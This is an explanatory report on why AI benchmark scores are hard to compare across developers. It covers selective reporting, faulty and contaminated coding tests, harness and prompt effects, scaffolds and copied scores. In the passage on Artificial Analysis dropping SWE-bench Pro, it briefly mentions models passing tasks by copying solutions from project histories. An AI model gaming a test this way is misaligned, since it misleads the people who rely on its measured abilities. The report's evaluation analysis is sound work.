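| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 77.1 | 49.5 |

Even the count of three overstates the overlap, because a group is included if just one of its models has a score. All three Indian scores belong to Sarvam's largest model. Param2 and Krutrim-2 have no reported result on GPQA Diamond.

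The leading models had scores on 23 of the 30 benchmarks, and the Indian models had scores on nine. No leading model had a reported score on four of those nine, including MMLU and the mathematics test MATH-500. Sarvam's largest model scored high on both, with 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, but there are no leading models' scores to compare these with directly. The Indian models had no scores in cybersecurity, image and video understanding, or scientific research.

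The newness of many benchmarks also limits the overlap. Of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements, 28.1 percent came out that year and another 31.6 percent the year before, so older models often lack results on them unless somebody tested those models later. AIME 2025, the most widely shared test, was already losing its value by the end of the year. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list a score of 100 percent on it for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

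A broad range of well-documented models thus share about four benchmarks, and a handful of the most prominent ones share perhaps six to thirteen. These benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and academic questions, mostly in English. In other subjects, or between a famous model and an obscure one, readers can expect very few shared results and often none.

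## Why developers report different benchmarks

Developers rarely explain why they left a benchmark out of an announcement. The best-documented reason is that a test has become too easy or turned out to be faulty, because OpenAI has published detailed accounts of why it gave up on two coding tests. Developers are also known to choose which results to show, but outsiders can almost never prove that a developer withheld a particular score because it was low. The evidence for the other causes is a mix of records and guesswork.

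### Choosing flattering results

A release announcement is partly an advertisement, so a developer has a motive to leave out tests on which its model trails. Baack and colleagues argue that developers show the public a curated subset of their internal tests. They call the benchmarks in announcements "flexible narrative devices" that help tell a story of progress. They studied the content of the announcements but did not interview developers or see any withheld scores, so they are inferring the motive.

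An older case shows how hard it is to establish a developer's motive. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan compared OpenAI's post about GPT-4o with Anthropic's earlier announcement of Claude 3. OpenAI had included only six of Anthropic's ten standard benchmarks, and its selection also differed from the one for GPT-4. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the missing four, but he had no way to check. OpenAI did not have to use Anthropic's list, and Chan warns that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, since even developers find it hard to know how good a model is.

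In a rare account from inside a company, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reports. He said the team used different models for different benchmarks. This goes further than leaving out a bad score, because readers would assume that all the results came from one model. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and openly criticized Meta, but the substitution had come to light almost immediately after Llama 4's release in April 2025.

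Some omissions are harder to explain as attempts to flatter a model. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest reported score on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, among the four leading models that Agarwal and Jain examined. Yet they found that Anthropic published no scores on three other coding benchmarks, DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench. Anthropic may have had weak results on those, since a model can lead on one coding benchmark and trail on another. It may also have thought one strong result was enough, or it may never have run the other tests.

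Developers choose how to label what a benchmark tests, as well as which results to report. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that developers labeled it that way in only 53.7 percent of releases. The table shows some of the other labels.

| Developer | How it has presented LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, or skills for acting as an agent |
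| Z.ai | Reasoning, or skills for acting as an agent |
| Mistral | Reasoning |
| xAI | First coding, later "Cost-efficient Intelligence" |
| Alibaba | Following instructions, "post-training" or simply "text" |

Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies for every benchmark. A reader who compares only the coding sections of two announcements could therefore miss a result that both developers published. Some of this inconsistency is innocent, because solving a programming problem does take reasoning and the industry has no standard list of skills. But the labels also change between releases from the same developer, so a reader cannot learn one company's system and rely on it.

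### Replacing tests that no longer work

Developers have a good reason to drop a saturated benchmark. Agarwal and Jain found that the leading developers had stopped reporting HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. One of Sarvam's models scores above 92 on both. Agarwal and Jain attribute the change to saturation, but note that a developer could also drop a test because of its cost or to make its model look better.

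SWE-bench Verified is a better example because OpenAI, which created the benchmark and later dropped it, gave its reasons. OpenAI announced the benchmark in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem reported in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a change that solves the problem. To pass, the change must satisfy tests that the model doesn't see, which check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the program still works.

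The tasks came from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. OpenAI found that it was rejecting correct answers, so it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept the 500 that seemed fair. Other developers adopted the resulting benchmark, and scores on it became a standard part of major releases.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were limiting the score, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent).

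| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task, for example, the model must make a program read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests require a new function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails.

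These faults roughly limit how high a model can legitimately score. If the other 418 tasks are sound, a model that solves all of them and none of the faulty ones scores 418 / 500, or 83.6 percent. The best model was already within three points of that.

A model can score above the ceiling if it was trained on the answers. This problem, known as contamination, can occur because the tasks and the original programmers' fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

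OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. The three were a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. A rise in the score could therefore reflect more exposure to the test rather than better programming ability.

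OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A review by AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

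Self-interest may have played a part in both decisions. The Decoder suggested that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially developers of open models, which would give OpenAI a strategic reason to retire it. The second decision came in the week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out. Agarwal and Jain give that model 73.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro, when leading models had already reached 80.3 percent by OpenAI's own account. (They give the same 73.0 for the model on DeepSWE, so one of the figures may be a slip.)

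Even so, the faults are real, and OpenAI could have had sound reasons for its decision even if the timing was convenient. It described specific tasks that anyone can look up, and its evidence counted against its own benchmark and its own model. Other organisations also moved away from these tests. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, had switched its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro because models were nearing the older test's ceiling.

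Replacing a benchmark leaves gaps in the table of scores even when no developer is hiding results. OpenAI has not reported SWE-bench Verified scores for its newer models, and older models have no SWE-bench Pro scores unless someone went back and tested them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) treats the episode as the most visible case of a wider problem and argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results.

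Developers do not always drop a test when it is found to be faulty, though. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that 29 percent of the text-only ones had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 announcements came after that review. The benchmark came out in January, so if its mentions had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, a little under half would have come after the review.

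### Benchmarks that developers write or pay for

If a developer writes its own benchmark and nobody else adopts it, the scores cannot be compared with other developers' scores. In the 2025 announcements, Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI featured ten of its own. Of the 36, 19 (52.8 percent) came out in 2025, compared with 28.1 percent of all the benchmarks in the announcements. Baack and colleagues see a growing trend, but they studied only one year of announcements, and developers may have written just as many benchmarks in earlier years and since stopped using them.

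Homemade benchmarks can explain only part of the lack of overlap. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 appeared in just one developer's announcements. Even if all 36 homemade benchmarks were among them, they would make up only about a quarter of the 146. Most of the benchmarks that a single developer reports therefore come from somebody else, and other developers could have run many of them.

A developer may also write a test because the existing ones are poor. SWE-bench Verified began this way and became the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements. After the two audits, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experts write from scratch, citing GDPval, its own test of professional work, as an example. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately, which reduces the risk of contamination, but other developers can't run private tasks unless the owner gives them access.

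Developers can also influence a benchmark by paying for it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers had agreed to keep the partnership quiet until then. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This does not show that OpenAI broke the promise, but readers of FrontierMath's first announcement could not have known about OpenAI's funding.

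### Different uses and the cost of testing

Some benchmarks don't apply to some models. Varya, from the Indian company Avataar AI, generates video, so Agarwal and Jain marked it "not applicable" on benchmarks made up of questions about existing videos. They also left out AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because researchers judge it by measures specific to that task.

Developers of general-purpose models may report different benchmarks because their customers have different needs. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in research, policy and industry about how they use benchmarks. Those who worked on products or policy often found public tests too remote from their needs, and some built their own tests. They could reject a model because of a low score, but a high score did not guarantee that they would use it. A developer selling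 to hospitals would have good reason to report different tests from one selling to programmers.

That last step is an inference, because the interviews, all with people in the United States, covered how people use benchmarks, not how developers choose which scores to publish. Baack and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that during 2025, tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge appeared in a smaller share of announcements, while tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) appeared in a larger share. This fits a change in what developers were selling, but they could also have been looking for tests that were not yet saturated.

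Cost may be another reason. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one run of GAIA, an agent benchmark that tests a general assistant, can cost $2,829. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 including marking. A single run also gives a noisy result, and eight runs would cost around $76,000.

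These prices keep some people from running tests. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench at less than half the price because many groups could not afford the original. When a university or small company leaves a cell empty, the test may well have been too expensive.

The largest developers can't easily cite the cost of testing as a reason. A $9,500 benchmark run is about 0.02 percent of the cost of training a $50 million model, and 50 runs at that price would come to less than 1 percent. Anthropic's 212 benchmark scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that a leading developer runs far more tests than it publishes. Staff time may be scarcer than money, especially if the developer wants to test its rivals' models under the same conditions as its own.

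### No agreed set of tests

Agarwal and Jain point out that even the leading developers have no single set of benchmarks that they all report. Because of this well-documented gap, a developer can leave out a test without breaking a rule or having to explain why. Unlike the other causes, however, it doesn't give the developer a reason to leave one out.

Reporting varies even where the stakes are high. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how developers describe their tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and found considerable differences between companies.

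Developers' habits can partly replace rules about which benchmarks to report. No rule required them to report SWE-bench Verified, but many did, and for a while readers could compare most leading models on it. When it failed, nobody had the authority to choose a successor. OpenAI recommended one, withdrew the recommendation five months later and did not name another, leaving each developer to choose for itself again.

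### Developers' reasons for not reporting social impacts

Interviews with developers offer more direct evidence of motives, but the main interview study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), concerns evaluations of social impact rather than capability. Its seven topics are bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

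They collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 were wholly third-party, 17 came entirely from the models' own developers, and in 20 a developer tested both its own models and other companies'. The researchers scored every report on each topic:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias |
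| 2 | A concrete result with little information about the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result and put it in context |

First-party reports averaged a score of 0.77, and third-party reports averaged 2.64. The first-party average probably includes results that developers published after release, because the study's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average only 0.56.

The gap between developers and outsiders comes partly from the study's method. Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, and accepted only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will nearly always explain how it measured bias, whereas a release report has to cover everything about a model and gets a zero for each topic it skips. The low first-party average is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

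Reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined. The yearly averages below combine the study's quarterly figures for release reports, weighted by the number of models.

| Year | Models | Bias | Environmental cost | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

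Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from the same developer, so a different mix of developers each year probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and its first two generations of Llama, but only mentioned it vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. However, the average for bias rose again to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, for 11 models.

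Disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest round of a model's training, shows a similar pattern. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored this disclosure in 17 model families. In 24 comparisons between releases in the same family, the score fell more often than it rose.

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten representatives of for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Some gave self-interested reasons. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

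Other interviewees described practical obstacles. One said that designing new evaluation methods takes an enormous amount of time, and another said that their organisation lacked the research staff. Bias depends heavily on context, which makes it hard to test in general. Energy use is difficult to convert into environmental impact without knowing where a data centre is, and some companies that rent out computing power will not reveal even the zip code. Sensitive content is easier to define and measure, and companies worry that a toxic reply could damage their reputation. Both reasons would help explain why sensitive content was the most consistently reported topic.

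Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gaps in reporting have different causes. Developers used to report environmental impact, so the decline suggests that their priorities changed. Developers have rarely covered privacy and working conditions well, which Reuel and colleagues attribute more to a lack of reliable methods. Only 8 percent of the first-party reports mentioned working conditions.

Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because release reports from non-profit developers had the same average score as those from companies, 0.56. Reports from universities did slightly better, at 0.77, and those from government organisations did worse, at 0.36.

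The study's ten interviews are too few to show how common a motive is, and the sample did not represent small organisations or developers outside Europe and North America. Some interviewees spoke about companies in general, which is weaker evidence than an account of their own employer's decisions. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was. Each annotator worked alone, with spot checks, and only a subset of 390 items got a second, independent score. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

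The motives may not apply to capability benchmarks either. A high coding score helps sell a model, so a developer that gets one will want to publish it. Even a small carbon footprint rarely wins customers, so a developer may decide not to measure it.

### Why an empty cell seldom reveals its cause

Agarwal and Jain use "not reported" to cover at least four situations. The developer may never have run the test, may have run it without disclosing the result, or may have left it out for strategic reasons, or the test may not apply to the model. Agarwal and Jain do not try to separate these situations because the public record isn't enough to tell them apart.

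A gap in a table can also come from the person who compiled it. Agarwal and Jain's overview lists no results for Gnani AI, one of the Indian developers in their survey, in any of the eight areas they covered. Gnani AI had published a result on a test of how well models call other software, but the test fell outside those areas, so the overview mentions it only in a note.

A missing score does not necessarily mean that the developer is hiding a poor result. Suppose there are 100 models, half of them good at coding and half poor, and the developers of half the models in each group run a certain coding test. They publish every good result and hide every poor one. The table then has 25 scores and 75 empty cells. Developers hid a result in only 25 of the empty cells. The other 50, two thirds of the empty cells, are blank because the developers never ran the test, and half of those 50 models are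 good at coding.

The likelihood that a missing score hides a poor result depends on how many developers run the test. If 90 out of 100 developers run it and half of those withhold a poor result, 55 scores are missing, and 45 of them (82 percent) were withheld. If only 10 run it and half withhold a poor result, 95 scores are missing, and only 5 of them were withheld. Suspicion is therefore more reasonable when a wealthy developer leaves out a cheap, well-known benchmark that it reported for its previous model. Even then, the developer may have found a fault in the test, as OpenAI did.

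Some missing scores have an obvious cause, such as a benchmark that came out after the model. For most others, readers can learn the cause only from the developer or an insider. An outsider can run the missing test and may find that the model does badly on it, but that result doesn't show whether the developer already knew.

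## Why the same benchmark name can hide different tests

Two scores in the same column of the score matrix may come from tests run in different ways. Epoch AI concludes that such differences make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark. How much the differences matter depends on the kind of benchmark.

### Prompts and answer formats

In 2022 the HELM team used three methods to test Meta's OPT model on HellaSwag, a passage-continuation benchmark. The first put each possible ending into a separate prompt with no solved examples, and picked the ending to which OPT gave the highest probability. OPT scored 79.1 percent. The second corrected for the probability OPT gave each ending without the passage, and the score fell to 54.8 percent. In the third, the prompt showed five solved examples and then listed all the endings, and OPT's output selected one. OPT scored 30.2 percent, while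 random guessing would score about 25 percent.

Testing every model with the same method does not fully solve the problem, because the method can favour one model. The HELM team compared OPT with Anthropic-LM on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

| Method | OPT | Anthropic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, with the correction | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Separate prompts | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| All options in one prompt | 30.9 | 69.6 |

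The two models score about the same on the first two methods and almost 39 points apart on the third. If OPT's developer had published its model's best result and Anthropic its model's worst, OPT would have appeared to lead by 14 points.

The solved examples matter too. Going from no examples to one helped on nearly every scenario the team tried, but adding more had no consistent benefit. The choice of examples usually made little difference, with exceptions such as OpenAI's davinci, which scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on one version of NaturalQuestions with three different sets of examples. Wording could matter even more. On the same scenario, one prompt format gave Anthropic-LM 67.3 percent but cut BLOOM's score from around 60 percent to 8.5 percent.

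All these scores come from prompting. Fine-tuning, as with T5 on HellaSwag, adds a further difference.

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI found that four public programs for running GPQA Diamond each used a different prompt. Their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With only 198 questions, that difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

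### How LLaMA 65B got two scores on MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's evaluation harness, on which the model scored 48.8 percent. Hugging Face got 63.6 percent with MMLU's original code, which Meta's figure was based on, and almost the same score with HELM's harness.

The prompts were nearly identical. EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The bigger difference was in how the harnesses turned the model's probabilities into an answer. The question about the 2008 financial crisis shows how this can change the result, here with invented probabilities:

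1. After the word "Answer:", the model gives the letter A, which is correct, a probability of 0.40. It gives D 0.20, and every other token less.
2. The original code and HELM's harness both go by the letter, so they pick A and mark the model right.
3. EleutherAI's harness also counts the wording of each option. Option A has 12 words and option D has eight. Suppose that each word is one token and that the model gives each a probability of 0.8.
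4. The whole of answer A then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.8¹² = 0.027, and the whole of answer D has 0.20 × 0.8⁸ = 0.034. The harness picks D and marks the model wrong.

The model ranked the right letter first throughout but was marked wrong because the right answer was four words longer. Dividing each answer's log probability by its number of tokens would rank A first again in this example, at −0.28 against −0.38.

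The choice of harness did not affect all models equally.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B trails LLaMA 65B by 7.8 points with the original code and leads it by 3.9 with EleutherAI's. GPT-NeoX even scores higher with EleutherAI's code, probably because it could hardly use the lettered format and did better when the wording of the answers counted. No fixed correction, such as adding 15 points to every EleutherAI score, would make the columns agree.

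Volunteers then rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. So even a score labelled "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" is ambiguous without a version or date.

A year later, Stanford CRFM ran MMLU on 25 models with HELM's standard prompts and compared the results with the developers' figures. The differences were smaller, at most 5.0 points, but still large enough to change the order of some models. Claude 2.1 scored higher than Mixtral 8x22B in the figures Anthropic and Mistral had reported (78.5 and 77.6), but lower in Stanford CRFM's runs (73.5 and 77.8).

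All eight closed models in the comparison scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models that anyone can download scored higher than reported, by 0.5 points on average. Stanford CRFM had to change its prompts for some Claude models, and the published results for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from internal versions that outsiders could not test, so these differences don't show that the closed developers inflated their scores.

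### Attempts, reasoning budgets and chance

Google announced Gemini Ultra with an MMLU score of 90.04 percent and compared that score with GPT-4's from an ordinary 5-shot prompt. Gemini's score came from a method in which the model reasons through each question many times and the majority answer counts if enough attempts agree. With an ordinary 5-shot prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below the 86.4 percent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

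The rule for counting attempts can greatly change a score. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt, which developers call "pass@1", it scores 60 percent on average. If at least two of three attempts must be right, it scores 64.8 percent. If one correct attempt out of three is enough, it scores 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 percent.

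Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the evaluator can set how much reasoning they do. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a score for the model's highest setting. The model produced 275 million tokens on the company's tests, while the median for comparable models was 72.8 million. Testing at the highest setting is a fair way to measure the best a model can do, but a customer who pays for a lower setting may get worse results.

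Epoch AI found that when it used gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning effort setting never reached the model, and low, medium and high all performed the same. Other services cut answers short or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer in this experiment, so an overloaded service could make a model look worse.

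Scores can also differ by chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools. Every run used the same 95 tasks and configuration, but the scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so a five-point lead based on one run each is weak evidence that one model is better. Part of the variation came from the grading, because a language model wrote new marking criteria for each run, a problem that a test with fixed answers would not have.

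### Tools and agent software

In agent benchmarks, the harness asks the questions and also gives the model tools, selects which parts of the earlier work the model sees, handles errors and determines when to stop. Evaluators often call this software a scaffold.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among similarly capable models. Six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with that scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

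This comparison is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues took the scores from a public leaderboard and the two Opus runs may have differed in other ways. Choosing six models of similar ability also guarantees a small gap between them. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent project, that allow a better comparison because two models each used the same two scaffolds on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified.

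| Model | SWE-Agent | General-purpose agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the variance of such scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold and their interaction, which is large when a scaffold helps some models much more than others. In this table, the model averages are each 11 points from the overall average of 40, so the variance due to the model is 11² = 121. The scaffold averages are each 17 points away, so the variance due to the scaffold is 17² = 289. The interaction is zero because both models score exactly 34 points lower with the weaker scaffold. The scaffold therefore accounts for 289 / 410, or 70 percent, of the variance.

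Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points with either scaffold, so a reader would get the order wrong only by mixing scaffolds and comparing GPT-5's 46 with Claude's 34. When the interaction between model and evaluation method is large, as with OPT and Anthropic-LM on OpenBookQA, the ranking depends on which shared method the evaluator picks.

Even the way a harness connects to a model can affect its score. Epoch AI notes that on tau-bench, which tests agents that deal with simulated users, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use.

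### Different versions of the test and the model

Benchmarks with similar names can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI found that GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using a scaffold that had previously scored 16 percent on the original SWE-bench.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI have left out some of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI uses 484. These omissions matter little. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks could in theory change a score by 3.2 points, but it would only move GPT-5 mini's from 59.9 to 59.8 percent. Epoch AI's overhaul of its scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026 had a much larger effect, raising scores so much that its default chart now shows only results from after the change.

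The dates of the problems matter in LiveCodeBench. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reports results on 175 problems from January to May 2025, but another developer may use problems from a different period under the same name.

A model's name can be ambiguous too. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos is for approved organisations in biology and cybersecurity. In a table from R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scores 88.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and Fable 5 scores 84.3 percent. Fable 5 scores lower because its safety system sometimes switches a task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The same row lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4 percent "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own coding agent.

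Outside testers had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker model. A chart with the article shows a fallback rate of 100 percent on the ProgramBench benchmark. Evaluators also treat such cases differently. According to the software company Vellum, Fable 5 got a zero on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, wherever its safeguards were triggered. Artificial Analysis instead labels its Fable 5.2 result "Default Fallback".

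Companies can also change a model they host without changing its name. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, therefore recorded the time of each run on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also stored the models' answers and scored those same answers again under different rules, so any change in the score must come from the scoring.

### Copied scores in comparison tables

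Developers sometimes copy rivals' published scores, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. This is cheaper than running the rivals' models, but any differences in test conditions then affect the comparison.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four model launches from one week in September 2026. Their tables give conflicting results for models already on the market.

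| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Google's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9 | – | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6 | – | 46.7 |

Google copied its 75.4 from Anthropic's announcement, so it does not confirm Anthropic's score. Mixing scores from different tables can also reverse a ranking. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's table gives its newer model, Fable 5.1, a score of 31.4, which is 4.5 points ahead of Opus 5. A reader who took the Opus 5 score from Meta's table instead would conclude that the older model scored 19 points higher.

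Marie is concerned that a developer may tune the setup for its own model and use older or lower-effort results for the others. He doesn't object to copying published scores as such. If the source is clear and the conditions are the same, a published score may be better than a rerun by someone who does not know how to set up the rival's model.

Some developers disclose where the numbers come from. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind reports its own scores as pass@1 with default sampling settings, averaged over several trials on smaller benchmarks. Scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless otherwise noted. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, Google DeepMind uses the result at the highest reasoning setting where one exists, and otherwise the best available result. Readers can learn from these notes that the columns may not be measured the same way, but not how much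 this affects the scores.

In *The novelty exposed* (November 2026), Türkoğlu measured how common copying is among developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. He drew a random sample of 40 technical reports, balanced by year, from 64 eligible ones.

| Where the comparison scores came from | Reports |
|---|---|
| Some or all copied from other reports | 22 |
| All compared models rerun under one setup | 8 |
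| Neither established | 10 |

Many of the 22 reports copy some rivals' scores and rerun the tests for others. Four of the eight reports with full reruns are among the ten sampled from 2025, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend. Only eight of the 40 reports include any third-party evaluation.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read and classified the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed about rerunning in 85 percent of the reports and about copying in 82 percent. A program checked that every passage they quoted was in the report, but no person has checked that the passages support the classifications, so the counts could be off by a few. The sample excludes closed models and open models without a linked paper, so the share of copied scores among all developers could be higher or lower.

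Türkoğlu points out that developers sometimes have to copy another model's scores because the model is not available to run. He asks them to say which scores they copied.

### Epoch AI's check of GPQA Diamond scores

Epoch AI found much better agreement than these differences might suggest when it compared eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs. For each developer, it used the best-performing model that it had also tested itself. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

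Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of its own score, a measure of that score's uncertainty. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if chance were its only cause. Values below 0.05 would count as significant.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
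| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

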